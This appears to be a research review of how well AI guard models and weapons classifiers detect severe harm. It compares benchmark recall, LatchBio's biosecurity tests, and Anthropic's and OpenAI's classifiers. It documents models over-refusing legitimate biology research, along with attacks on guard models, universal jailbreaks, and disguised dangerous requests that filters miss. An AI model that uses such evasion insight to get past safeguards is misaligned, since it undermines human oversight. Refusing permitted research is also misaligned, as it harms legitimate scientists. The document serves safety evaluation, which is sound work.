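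The explanation works less well for threats. Nemotron's taxonomy has a category for them too, but the model missed 39% of them. Harsh and colleagues gave GPT-OSS Safeguard written policies for their own categories, but it caught only 9% of the profanity and 11% of the threats. The benchmark used one set of policies, so it is unknown whether different wording would have raised these figures.

A test can leave out categories too. Harsh and colleagues based theirs on the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute. They read it as separating safety from security, privacy and four other kinds of risk. They kept only safety and defined the eight categories within it themselves. They classed terrorism and weapons as security, so they removed texts on those subjects from BeaverTails. For the same reason, they removed 132 HarmBench requests about cybercrime and illegal activity,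 and 109 StrongREJECT requests about non-violent crimes and illegal goods. Altogether, they removed 58% of the BeaverTails texts, though many of those concerned milder subjects, such as political content.

The benchmark's overall recall is therefore almost useless for judging how well a guard model detects requests for help with weapons. HarmBench also has prompts about chemical and biological weapons. The paper doesn't list these among its exclusions, so a few may remain, but all the remaining HarmBench prompts make up only 0.2% of the unsafe texts. A guard model could miss every weapons request and still rank first. A macro average would not reveal this, since it can only include categories that have examples.

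As with the Wikipedia threats, the pooled score hides failures on small groups of texts in the test. Qwen Guard had the highest overall recall but missed 70 of the 154 StrongREJECT requests, which ask for help with things like violence. Six other models caught all or nearly all 154.

### Nineteen guard models and harmless counterparts

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided some of these problems in *POLY-GUARD*. They collected more than 150 safety policies from companies, regulators and professional bodies in eight fields, and extracted over 1,000 rules from them. For each rule, they had language models with few safety restrictions write examples that broke it. They then used further prompts to turn these into harmless examples on the same topic, so a guard model that flags every mention of a topic would raise many false alarms.

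In a test of 19 guard models, recall varied greatly from field to field. Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of the harmful examples in cybersecurity and 60% of those from online communities, but only 3% of those based on the EU's data protection law. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught between 11% and 13% on social media and almost none elsewhere. WildGuard's recall ranged from 50% on computer code to 90% on data protection.

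Of the 19 models, 14 had their highest recall in cybersecurity, which includes malware and phishing. These harms can be severe, while many of the data protection and workplace rules concern less dangerous conduct. As in the 2026 benchmark, the models did well on some of the more severe material and badly on some of the milder material. The wording of malware requests may signal harm more clearly than the wording of privacy violations.

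Newer models sometimes did worse. Llama Guard 2 caught 60% of the data protection examples, the larger version of Llama Guard 3 caught 25%, and Llama Guard 4 caught 3%. Kang and colleagues report that successive versions in a series covered more kinds of risk but could get worse on common ones. Changes in what developers wanted the models to flag seem a more likely cause than a lack of examples, since the number available to developers presumably grew over time.

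Kang and colleagues also tested how well the models withstood deliberate attempts to fool them. They added to the harmful examples a false notice that the taxonomy had changed, an unrelated reasoning task, or text meant to dictate the model's verdict. They then used automated methods to make these additions more effective. Most models remained vulnerable, but they resisted the attacks better on high-severity risks than on less severe ones.

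This result concerns how much an attack changes a verdict, so it doesn't show that the models caught more of the severe material before the attack. Severe examples may contain more signs of harm and so start with a higher score, which an attacker must then overcome. Language models wrote the examples, so the severe ones may also be more blatant than what real users write. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that severity itself makes harmful content harder to recognise.

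### Comparisons headed by a single score

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which the testing company Artificial Analysis produced in partnership with NVIDIA, ranks guard models by their average F1 on three datasets. NVIDIA makes several of the ranked models, though Artificial Analysis says it ran the analysis independently. The datasets contain 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts; 1,699 from WildGuardTest; and 450 from XSTest, which researchers wrote to expose unnecessary refusals.

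Each dataset counts for a third of the average, so a typical XSTest prompt has about 11 times the influence of a ToxicChat prompt. The 250 safe prompts in XSTest contain words common in unsafe requests, and false alarms on these prompts can lower a model's average considerably. A developer who cares mainly about severe harm might want different weights.

Artificial Analysis also reports each model's recall and the share of safe prompts it allowed, which show whether the model tends to miss harm or to block harmless text. It gives no results for individual harm categories, though the article lists the 23 categories in the taxonomy for one of NVIDIA's models, including threats, illegal weapons and self-harm. Artificial Analysis advises operators of high-stakes products to give more weight to recall on the harms that concern them than to the average F1, but operators would have to measure that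 recall themselves.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) has since introduced another single score, an index for chat models that combines five evaluations of how well they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index measures the chat models' own refusals, so it can't be used to judge a guard model that an operator might place in front of them.

Two models with similar overall scores can make very different mistakes. In Hu's test of about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, Google's Gemma 2 9B was 83% accurate and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini was 85% accurate. Gemma missed 7.5% of the harmful items and flagged 27% of the harmless ones, while GPT-4.1 mini missed 25% and flagged 6%. An operator who wanted to catch rare, severe harm might choose Gemma despite its lower accuracy, if reviewers could handle the extra flags.

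Models with similar F1 scores can show an even larger difference in recall when the false positive rate is fixed. *Iris Content Guard* reports an F1 of 88.8% on users' requests for its own model, Iris, and 88.5% for the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. With each model's threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful requests and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. DeepSeek's scores tend to lie close to 0 or 1, so a threshold high enough to meet the 5% limit also removes many correct flags.

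The Iris tests include weapons, which the 14-model benchmark left out. At the same threshold, Iris caught 61.1% of harmful requests about chemical weapons, well below its 78.6% across all categories, and the best other model caught 65.6%. This is some of the clearest evidence for the hypothesis because the category is severe and the false positive rate is controlled. But the result comes from the developers' own benchmark, and some of the shortfall may reflect how hard it is to tell a dangerous chemistry question from an ordinary one. In another severe category, harmful replies about child safety that involved no sexual content, Iris caught 94.9% and the best other model caught 42%.

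## Six guard models tested on dangerous biology requests

The comparison of 14 guard models barely covered weapons. In August 2026 LatchBio, a company that makes data-analysis software for biologists, tested six guard models on biology tasks that could help someone do serious harm. According to LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, Llama Guard 4 caught the largest share of the dangerous tasks, 76%, but also refused 55% of legitimate research.

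LatchBio ran the test because the French company Mistral AI had just released a guard model, Shieldstral, without results on tasks such as viral engineering. Operators describe their policy to Shieldstral in plain language, and it returns a score between 0 and 1. Mistral AI advertises these scores as calibrated in *Introducing Shieldstral*.

### Dangerous tasks without dangerous words

The tasks came from a benchmark that LatchBio and American Wetware had published in July. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) describes 107 tasks written by 14 specialists. The 61 routine tasks come from published research and often contain alarming words such as "pathogen". The 46 dangerous tasks are fictional and avoid obvious warning words. Their hazard becomes clear only to someone who analyses the accompanying data.

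Wintermute and colleagues first gave the tasks to chat models working as agents, in 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. These systems refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the dangerous ones. Nearly all of them refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the dangerous ones. Most refusals came from a filter that the provider runs separately from the model. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model declined another 4%.

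Providers keep their safeguards secret, so this experiment couldn't show which part of a system had failed. LatchBio therefore tested open guard models, which it could run separately from any larger system. It took 33 dangerous and 40 routine tasks and pasted the data files into the text. It then ran each guard model three times on each task and used the majority verdict.

Shieldstral and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard accept written policies, so LatchBio gave them a biosecurity policy. It required them to refuse anything that gave meaningful help towards biological weapons or dual-use pathogens and toxins, and to allow general, educational or defensive work that gave no such help. The other four models used their own categories.

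### Recall and refused research

The counts below come from LatchBio's percentages and totals. WildGuard's recall is inferred from its overall score, which LatchBio says equals Shieldstral's best.

| Guard model | Dangerous tasks caught, of 33 | Routine tasks refused, of 40 | Correct verdicts, of 73 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 4 | 25 (76%) | 22 (55%) | 43 |
| WildGuard | 11 (33%) | 11 (27.5%) | 40 |
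| gpt-oss-safeguard | 8 (24%) | 11 (27.5%) | 37 |
| Nemotron | 3 (9%) | 5 (12.5%) | 38 |
| Shieldstral, most aggressive threshold | 8 (24%) | more than 20 | at most 27 |
| Shieldstral, most accurate threshold | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The sixth model, Qwen3Guard, refused 14 routine tasks (35%). LatchBio gives Nemotron an overall score of 28%, but its other figures for Nemotron work out to 38 correct verdicts out of 73, or 52%.

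A program that never flagged anything would get 40 of the 73 tasks right, only three fewer than Llama Guard 4. With so few tasks, the true share of dangerous tasks Llama Guard 4 catches could be from about 59% to 87%, and the true share of routine tasks it refuses could be from 40% to 69%. These ranges overlap, so even the best result is only weak evidence that the model can tell the two kinds of task apart. The share of dangerous tasks that gpt-oss-safeguard and Nemotron caught was slightly lower than the share of routine tasks they refused.

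Llama Guard 4 flagged dangerous tasks about 1.4 times as often as routine ones. If one in 1,000 biology requests hid a hazard of this kind, roughly one in 730 of its flags would be correct, so the flags would be nearly useless in practice.

LatchBio tried thresholds other than Shieldstral's default of 0.5, and none gave more correct verdicts than flagging nothing. Shieldstral's ROC AUC was 0.41, so routine tasks tended to score higher than dangerous ones. The average score was 0.072 for routine tasks and 0.005 for dangerous ones. With an average that low, none of the 33 dangerous tasks could have been flagged by majority verdict at the default threshold.

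The reversed order could be due to chance, since a sample of this size is compatible with a true ROC AUC anywhere from about 0.28 to 0.54. But even 0.54 is close to guessing. A lower threshold would probably have caught many of the Wikipedia threats that one simple classifier missed, but it would not have helped Shieldstral separate the harmful biology tasks from the harmless ones.

### Names instead of purposes

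The routine tasks that guard models refused most often all involved a recognisable disease or hazard. Five of the six models refused tasks involving genetic tools for Salmonella, a gene drive (an engineered gene that spreads through a mosquito population) against malaria, a mouse model of multiple sclerosis, and how a meningitis virus binds. Four refused a task involving an Ebola diagnostic test. All were basic or defensive research. LatchBio suspects that the models' training texts link these names with outbreaks and danger, and that the models react to this link rather than to the task's purpose.

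This explanation is plausible, but LatchBio reports no direct test of it, such as replacing only the disease name with a harmless one. It also fits multiple sclerosis poorly, because that disease isn't infectious.

Wintermute and colleagues also attribute the chat models' refusals to surface wording, citing a close correlation between refusal rates on routine and dangerous tasks across the 16 systems (r = 0.91). However, the same correlation would appear if some systems were stricter than others, because a stricter system refuses more of both kinds of task, whatever triggers its refusals.

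Their better evidence is that nearly every system refused routine tasks more often than dangerous ones. This result also follows partly from the benchmark's design. The specialists wrote dangerous tasks without obvious warning words and chose routine tasks that often contain them, so a filter that reacts to words will tend to refuse the routine tasks and allow the dangerous ones. The benchmark can show that such a filter misses concealed hazards, but not how many open requests for help with weapons the filter would stop.

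Other evidence suggests that open requests are much easier. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests chat models on biology prompts built from public databases of drug targets and pathogen proteins. In its published rankings, nine models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts. They also refused between 3% and 91% of the benign ones, so the benchmark ranks models by the difference between the two rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. By that measure, Llama Guard 4 would score 0.21 on LatchBio's tasks and gpt-oss-safeguard would score −0.03.

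Some evidence also suggests that models don't react only to words. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, tests chat models on the benchmark introduced in *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), which has 542 prompts that PhD-level experts wrote and sorted by risk. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, overcautious models refused questions closely related to dangerous knowledge, which SecureBio interprets as errors of judgement rather than blanket refusals. Both accounts could be right if chat models understand more biology than the smaller guard models.

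The reasoning that gpt-oss-safeguard writes before its verdict also goes beyond reactions to names. It mentioned "dual-use", the right concept, in 68–81% of runs. But in 84% of runs on dangerous tasks it concluded that the request was benign, in at least one case without the analysis that would have revealed the hazard.

The model made a different mistake on the malaria gene drive request. It identified the work as defensive but refused because LatchBio's policy allows defensive work only if it gives no meaningful help towards something dangerous. Different wording might have changed that verdict.

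LatchBio also found that correct verdicts on dangerous tasks came with more reasoning than wrong ones (a median of 343 words against 141), while on routine tasks the wrong verdicts came with more (321 against 202). It suggests that extra reasoning uncovers hidden threats but can also lead the model to refuse harmless work. A simpler explanation is that the model writes more when it refuses. On both kinds of task, the median was over 300 words for refusals and about 200 or fewer for acceptances, so length may have little to do with whether the verdict was right.

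### Correct flags for the wrong reason

Llama Guard 4 labels each flag with a category. One category is indiscriminate weapons, which Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* defines as content that helps create chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or high-yield explosive weapons. The model applied this label 34 times to legitimate research, including work on Ebola and mpox vaccines, but only 3 times to dangerous tasks.

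These numbers must count runs, because the model refused only 22 routine tasks. On that reading, the weapons category appeared in 28% of the 120 routine runs and 3% of the 99 dangerous ones. An operator who used the same majority vote but acted only on weapons flags would have caught at most one of the 33 dangerous tasks.

Llama Guard 4 flagged most of the dangerous tasks it caught as "code interpreter abuse", a category Meta intended for attacks on the software that runs a model's code, such as attempts to escape from a restricted environment. LatchBio thinks the model was reacting to scripts or data files in the request. If so, its 76% recall has little to do with biology and could fall sharply on requests without such files. An operator whose product doesn't run code might reasonably ignore this category and lose most of the recall without knowing it. Even if the operator keeps the category,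 a reviewer could miss the biological hazard by closing the case after finding no attack on any software.

Meta's own tests wouldn't have revealed the problem. Llama Guard 4 had a recall of 69% and a false positive rate of 11% in the English tests, but these figures are averages across 13 categories, which are all of the model's categories except code interpreter abuse. They also come from tests on AI replies, while LatchBio tested requests.

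Other models assigned stranger categories. Qwen3Guard labelled the malaria gene drive as sexual content, and a study of the evolutionary tree of flu viruses as a jailbreak, meaning an attempt to trick a model into breaking its rules. A test that checks only the "safe" or "unsafe" verdict counts a flag as correct whatever the category.

In a second version of their agent test, Wintermute and colleagues asked each model to judge whether it should accept a task. They counted a refusal of a dangerous task as correct only if the model also named a risk that a human reviewer had assigned to that task. GPT-5.5 and Grok met this stricter standard on 14.5–19.6% of the dangerous tasks, compared with a refusal rate of 13% when they were just told to do the work. Wintermute and colleagues call these figures preliminary because filters blocked many requests before the models could judge them.

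### Labels that take a specialist

Active learning and other ways of finding rare examples depend on labellers who can recognise the harm. Most people can recognise a hateful threat after some training, but very few can tell what a biological construct would do. People who label chatbot conversations would probably mistake many of LatchBio's dangerous tasks for ordinary laboratory work.

Specialists are expensive. LatchBio's job advertisement *Bioinformatics Engineer* (2026) offers $120,000 to $180,000 a year plus equity for someone to judge where routine biology becomes dangerous. OpenAI suggests training a dedicated classifier for more complex risks, which can take tens of thousands of labels. If a specialist needed an hour per label, 20,000 labels would take about ten years of work and cost $1.2 million to $1.8 million in salary. A large AI company could easily pay this, but it is a lot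 to spend on one category of a guard model it gives away.

Severity also limits how widely developers can share such labels. Wintermute and colleagues released only two of their 107 tasks and restrict access to the full set, which is normal practice in biosecurity. This is sensible, but it means the makers of open guard models can't simply download good examples of the most severe harms, the way they can download examples of insults.

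Developers often use language models to write and check examples instead. Mistral trained Shieldstral on 54.1 million samples (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026, *Shieldstral*), so a general shortage of data can't explain the model's failure. To remove wrong labels from public datasets, Mistral's team had a language model classify the samples again and discarded those whose new label differed from the original. This check apparently involved no human review, unlike OpenAI's check of its 2022 training data, so it may also have deleted examples of concealed hazards that the language model failed to recognise.

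Mistral's tests could miss the gap for a similar reason. On texts about weapons of mass destruction, Calvi and colleagues report an F1 of 93.6% for Shieldstral, 96.6% for gpt-oss-safeguard and 67.8% for Llama Guard 4, but Llama Guard 4 did best of the three on LatchBio's tasks. A language model produced Mistral's test texts by rewriting harmless ones to make them unsafe. The texts that a classifier was supposed to leave unflagged were also unsafe, but concerned conventional weapons. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising words such as "anthrax", and the test included no legitimate research that such a classifier would wrongly flag.

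A written policy doesn't solve the problem either. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for highly nuanced subjects, which seem to include biosecurity. But OpenAI trained it from the general-purpose gpt-oss models without adding biological data. A policy can define which outcomes are dangerous, but the model still needs to know enough biology to work out what a request would lead to.

Specialists may also disagree about the correct label. Wintermute and colleagues say that not all of their routine tasks are perfectly safe, and that no single pattern of refusals is right for every product. A public chatbot might refuse some requests that a service for verified scientists should accept. SecureBio has a separate tier for such cases, described in its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) as potentially risky topics that verified researchers should be able to ask about. A guard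 model that receives only the text of a request can't determine whether the person is verified, so more labels wouldn't settle these cases.

### How far the results apply

LatchBio's dangerous tasks were deliberately written to conceal the hazard, so they are harder than a representative sample of misuse would be. Nobody knows what share of real attempts are disguised this way. The recall figures therefore cover only one kind of deception, and recall on all dangerous biology requests is probably higher.

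The guard models were also at a disadvantage because they had to read long biological data files as plain text, without the software a biologist would use. WildGuard sometimes gave no verdict and instead repeated a phrase or made up sequences. Mistral AI's model documentation, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, says that obfuscated inputs and very long documents can make the model less reliable. Some of the misses may therefore come from unfamiliar input rather than weak knowledge of biology, but an operator whose users upload such files would still have the same misses.

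LatchBio acknowledges that a complete system has other safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version of the model rarely refused requests in one biosecurity test when OpenAI's separate biology classifiers were switched off, but every version with the full production safeguards refused them. Commercial systems may also use purpose-built classifiers, which LatchBio didn't test here.

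A more capable model may recognise some of the hazards itself. In a later test by LatchBio, xAI's Grok 4.6 was the only chat model to refuse more than half of the dangerous tasks while completing more than half of the routine ones. Nearly all its refusals came from the model rather than a filter, and LatchBio attributes them to reasoning about what each experiment was meant to produce. This supports the view that the guard models lacked understanding. However, Grok worked as an agent that could examine the data, so its better results could be due to its knowledge, its tools or both.

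LatchBio has a commercial interest in the subject because refusals get in the way of the biologists who use its software. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, a co-author of the benchmark, on using AI for bioengineering: "my daily experience is one of frustration". According to LatchBio's *Latch Biosecurity*, the company also sells biosecurity audits and adversarial testing to AI developers. It may win more of this work if existing safeguards look weak. These interests could have influenced which 73 of the 107 tasks LatchBio used, a choice it doesn't explain, though they don't make the counts wrong. Outsiders can't easily repeat the test because most of the tasks are secret.

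None of the guard models' developers appears to have publicly responded to the results. When ROOST, a nonprofit that supports open safety tools, added Shieldstral to its collection, Mistral's Pierre Stock welcomed outside testing in general terms but did not mention LatchBio.

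## Classifiers built for nuclear and biological weapons

The guard models in LatchBio's test cover many kinds of harm. Anthropic and OpenAI also run classifiers built for weapons and a few other grave harms. Some have a published recall of about 95% on conversations as rare and severe as any in this field. These results are the strongest evidence against the hypothesis, although most of the figures come from the companies themselves and from test sets that differ greatly from ordinary traffic.

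### A nuclear classifier built with the US government

A private company can't easily judge which questions about nuclear weapons are dangerous, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment, and in 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier for nuclear conversations. The partners built it in four steps:

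1. NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators that separate possible weapons development from talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of classification that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that works in real time.
3. Starting from NNSA's example prompts, Anthropic generated test prompts, some concerning and some benign, and ran the classifier on them.
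4. NNSA checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then revised the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

With synthetic prompts, Anthropic didn't have to show NNSA its users' conversations, and NNSA didn't have to reveal secrets. There were more than 300 of these prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

The classifier flagged 94.8% of the concerning prompts and none of the benign ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. Every error was therefore a miss, which makes it possible to work out the share s of prompts that were concerning:

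$$s \times (1 - 0.948) = 1 - 0.962, \qquad s \approx 0.73$$

In a set of 300, about 220 prompts would be concerning and 80 benign. The classifier missed about a dozen of the 220, so its true recall on prompts like these is probably between 91% and 97%. The false positive rate is much less certain, because 80 benign prompts without a false alarm are compatible with a rate of nearly 4% by the 3/n limit. Anthropic writes that the result suggests the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but 80 prompts are too few to support that.

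The test results are consistent with a false positive rate of either 0.1% or 3.7%. If one in 1,000 conversations about nuclear subjects were concerning, about half of the classifier's flags would be correct at the lower rate, but only about one in 40 would be correct at the higher rate.

The accuracy of 96.2% also depends on the mix of prompts. With the same recall and no false alarms, accuracy would be 97.4% on a test that was half benign and over 99.99% on a test with one concerning prompt in 1,000. A program that flagged everything would score 73% on Anthropic's test. The published scores may be somewhat optimistic, because Anthropic revised the classifier between rounds and doesn't say whether the final figures come from new prompts.

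### False alarms during a news event

Anthropic then ran the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic. Events in the Middle East had drawn attention to nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic corrected these mistakes with hierarchical summarisation, a step that reviews many flagged conversations together. A conversation about a country's nuclear programme may look suspicious on its own, but it is easier to recognise as a discussion of current events when it is reviewed with others on the same subject.

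This kind of review removes false alarms without raising the classifier's threshold, which would make the classifier miss more harmful conversations. But it can't recover a conversation that the classifier never flagged. It might also dismiss a genuine attempt that resembles the news discussions around it, and Anthropic reports no test of this.

The evidence on recall in real use is thin. Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know about the classifier, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts, and the classifier flagged them. Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts they sent, or how many genuine attempts the classifier has found among users.

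Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute with a background in nuclear safety, calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and security theatre. Khlaaf argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier has nothing to protect if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Anthropic argues for the classifier on the grounds that the physics behind reactors also applies to weapons and that models are becoming more capable.

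If Khlaaf's objection is right, a missed conversation could do less harm than Anthropic assumes, but the classifier recognises concerning conversations just as well. A flag could also be a useful sign of what a user is planning, even if Claude knows nothing secret.

### Training data generated from written rules

Anthropic's other weapons classifiers also cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and Anthropic trains them on synthetic data. Developers begin with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content to allow. For example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that Claude then writes many requests and replies for each class of content, and Anthropic varies their language and style. When a new threat appears, developers can change the rules and generate new data. The accompanying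 paper adds that large pools of benign requests and replies help limit false alarms.

This method largely removes the shortage of examples. Anthropic's researchers trained a later classifier on only about a quarter of their data because more examples didn't improve it. But in 2022, a large amount of synthetic text made OpenAI's moderation model worse, apparently because many labels were wrong. Claude writes far better than GPT-3 did, and rules that pair forbidden content with similar permitted content probably make the labels more accurate.

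Anthropic tested the first version with 10,000 synthetic attack prompts. The share that succeeded fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by a statistically insignificant 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The classifiers also increased the computation required by 23.7%.

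In a week-long public contest, 339 people got past at least one of eight questions about chemical weapons. Four got past all eight, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most or all questions of a given kind.

### A cheap first stage and a stronger second one

The successor, which Anthropic described in January 2026, screens conversations in two stages. A cheap classifier checks everything and passes suspicious conversations to a stronger one, which decides whether to refuse. If the first stage has recall r₁ and false positive rate f₁, and the second has r₂ and f₂ on the conversations that reach it, then

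$$\text{recall} = r_1 r_2, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = f_1 f_2$$

Suppose the first stage catches 99% of harmful conversations and passes on 5.5% of harmless ones. If the second catches 96% of the harmful conversations it receives and wrongly refuses 0.9% of the harmless ones, the whole system has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. The second stage can't recover anything that the first one misses, so the first needs a low threshold. Developers can set it low because a false alarm at that stage wastes only some computing time.

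The recall figures in this example are invented, but the others are close to real ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first stage passed about 5.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic to the next stage in December 2025, and that the whole system would have refused 0.05%.

Compute use falls in a similar way. In an earlier version, the first classifier took about a third as much compute to run as the stronger second classifier, which received about 10% of the traffic. The total was therefore about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The final version replaces the first classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that Claude already computes while it writes, which takes almost no extra compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds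 about 1% to the compute needed to run a large Claude model.

The probe has to give a score after every token (a word or part of a word), but the training labels apply to whole conversations. With ordinary log loss, training would penalise the probe for treating the harmless opening of a harmful conversation as harmless. Cunningham's team therefore gave the loss at each token t the weight

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

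Here z̄ is the probe's raw score, averaged over 16 tokens, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Tokens that look harmless get almost no weight, while confident false alarms get a lot, which is appropriate because one flag blocks the rest of the reply. Removing either the weights or the averaging let more attacks through. These weights direct training to the part of a conversation that makes it harmful, whereas the class weights in the comment classifiers acted much like a change of threshold.

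The second stage reads the request and the reply together, because some replies look harmless on their own. It then combines its score with the probe's. The probe and the second stage made less similar errors than two ordinary classifiers did, and combining them worked better than using either alone. The reported gain may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the test data to choose the best mixture.

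The next table compares four of Anthropic's systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got usable answers to more than five of eight weapons questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities | Test queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for both | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
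| Two stages | 28% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues give for their own version of the older design. Anthropic reports a fall of 87%, but measures it from 0.38%, a figure from the small 2025 sample. Adding the probe to the two-stage system slightly raised refusals, so its main benefit was that it reduced compute.

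The attack results are encouraging but imprecise. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with a roughly 12% chance of producing one or none. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Experts outside the bounty programme found some for the two-stage version without a probe, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

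These tests measure how hard it is to get past the classifiers on purpose, not what share of all harmful requests the classifiers catch. Someone who asks openly is presumably easier to detect than a paid attacker.

### Who receives the false alarms

Even at a refusal rate of 0.05%, most refusals are probably mistakes. If people sought help with weapons in one conversation out of 100,000 and the system caught every case, only one refusal in 50 would be correct.

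The average also doesn't show whether some kinds of requests are refused more often than others. Cunningham and colleagues note that the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did. If scientific conversations made up 1% of traffic and received all the false alarms, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that 5% of scientific conversations were refused.

Independent results suggest that the burden on biologists can be much heavier. When SecureBio repeated its biology test through October and early November 2026, one Anthropic model at first answered only about 37% of the benign prompts, and later about 57%. Some of these prompts are deliberately close to the boundary between benign and harmful, and the test doesn't separate the classifiers' refusals from the model's own. Still, a system can raise almost no false alarms on general traffic while blocking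 many of the people who work in the field it covers.

### OpenAI's biology monitor

OpenAI also screens for biological and chemical weapons in two stages, but its first stage only has to recognise the topic. It passes anything related to biology to a reasoning model, which compares the content with a taxonomy of biological threats and blocks the high-risk kinds. Biology is a common subject, so the first classifier does not have to learn from rare examples.

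OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7% for the topic classifier. The reasoning model has a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7% on a deliberately hard test, which included attacks that an earlier version had missed. OpenAI says it chose high recall even though this lowered precision, and accepts that the monitor will sometimes block safe uses. Operators who raise a threshold to avoid false alarms make the opposite choice.

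OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, from July 2026, gives the recall of the two stages together:

| Area | Overall | Requests | Replies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology | 94.8% | 87.7% | 89.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 80.6% | 74.9% | 79.8% |

The overall biology figure matches the nuclear classifier's by coincidence. It is higher than the figures for requests and replies, presumably because the monitor has two chances to catch each conversation. If its misses on requests and replies were unrelated, it would miss only about 1.3% of biology conversations (12.3% of 10.3%), but it missed 5.2%. For cybersecurity, the same calculation gives 5%, but the monitor missed 19.4%. Requests that are hard to recognise as dangerous probably tend to get replies that are also hard to recognise, so a second check adds less protection than it seems to.

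Both areas involve severe harm, and each has a dedicated monitor of the same design, but the monitor missed almost four times as large a share in cybersecurity. Defenders and attackers often need the same help finding weaknesses in software, so the boundary of the category may be harder to define. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of its tests, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the ones it was shown, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

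The test set combines borderline or plausibly dangerous conversations from real use, cases from OpenAI's investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour that OpenAI hasn't seen in practice. Subject experts checked the examples. This test set isn't a sample of traffic either, and its borderline cases make it harder than a random sample would be. But if OpenAI's existing classifiers helped to find the real conversations, the test leaves out harm that those classifiers miss. OpenAI gives no false positive rate with these figures, so they can't be compared fairly with recall on milder categories.

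OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the same two-stage design and reports that the reasoning model performs about as well as the one for GPT-5.5.

### Tests by outsiders

Developers have an interest in good results, and they choose both the test examples and the figures to publish. OpenAI says it withholds some details because they could help attackers, which is reasonable but makes its claims harder to check. OpenAI and Anthropic do let outsiders test their systems. For example, NNSA confirmed the labels in Anthropic's nuclear test, and OpenAI showed AISI the exact wording of its policies and the monitor's reasoning.

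SecureBio's results in the GPT-6 Astra card are less favourable than OpenAI's own. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and answered 99% of the benign ones. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% and answered 95.3%. These figures cover the model and its classifiers together. Part of the gap from OpenAI's 94.8% may reflect disagreement about which requests are dangerous, since OpenAI measures recall against its own policy.

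GPT-6 Astra's higher recall came with almost five times as many refusals of benign requests. If the scores of harmful and benign requests followed bell curves of equal width, both results would lie on nearly the same ROC curve. A lower threshold could therefore explain most of the change, even if the newer system is no better at telling harmful requests from benign ones.

The most worrying outside result is that GPT-5.5 refused few of the disguised dangerous tasks in an agent test by Wintermute and colleagues, despite OpenAI's filter. A recall near 95% may therefore hold only for recognisable requests and could be far lower for well-disguised ones.

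The best systems do well in attack tests. The security company Gray Swan's public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 1.4% chance of succeeding against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Outside tests can also lead to fixes. After SecureBio reported that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests without its classifiers, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request in the same test without them.

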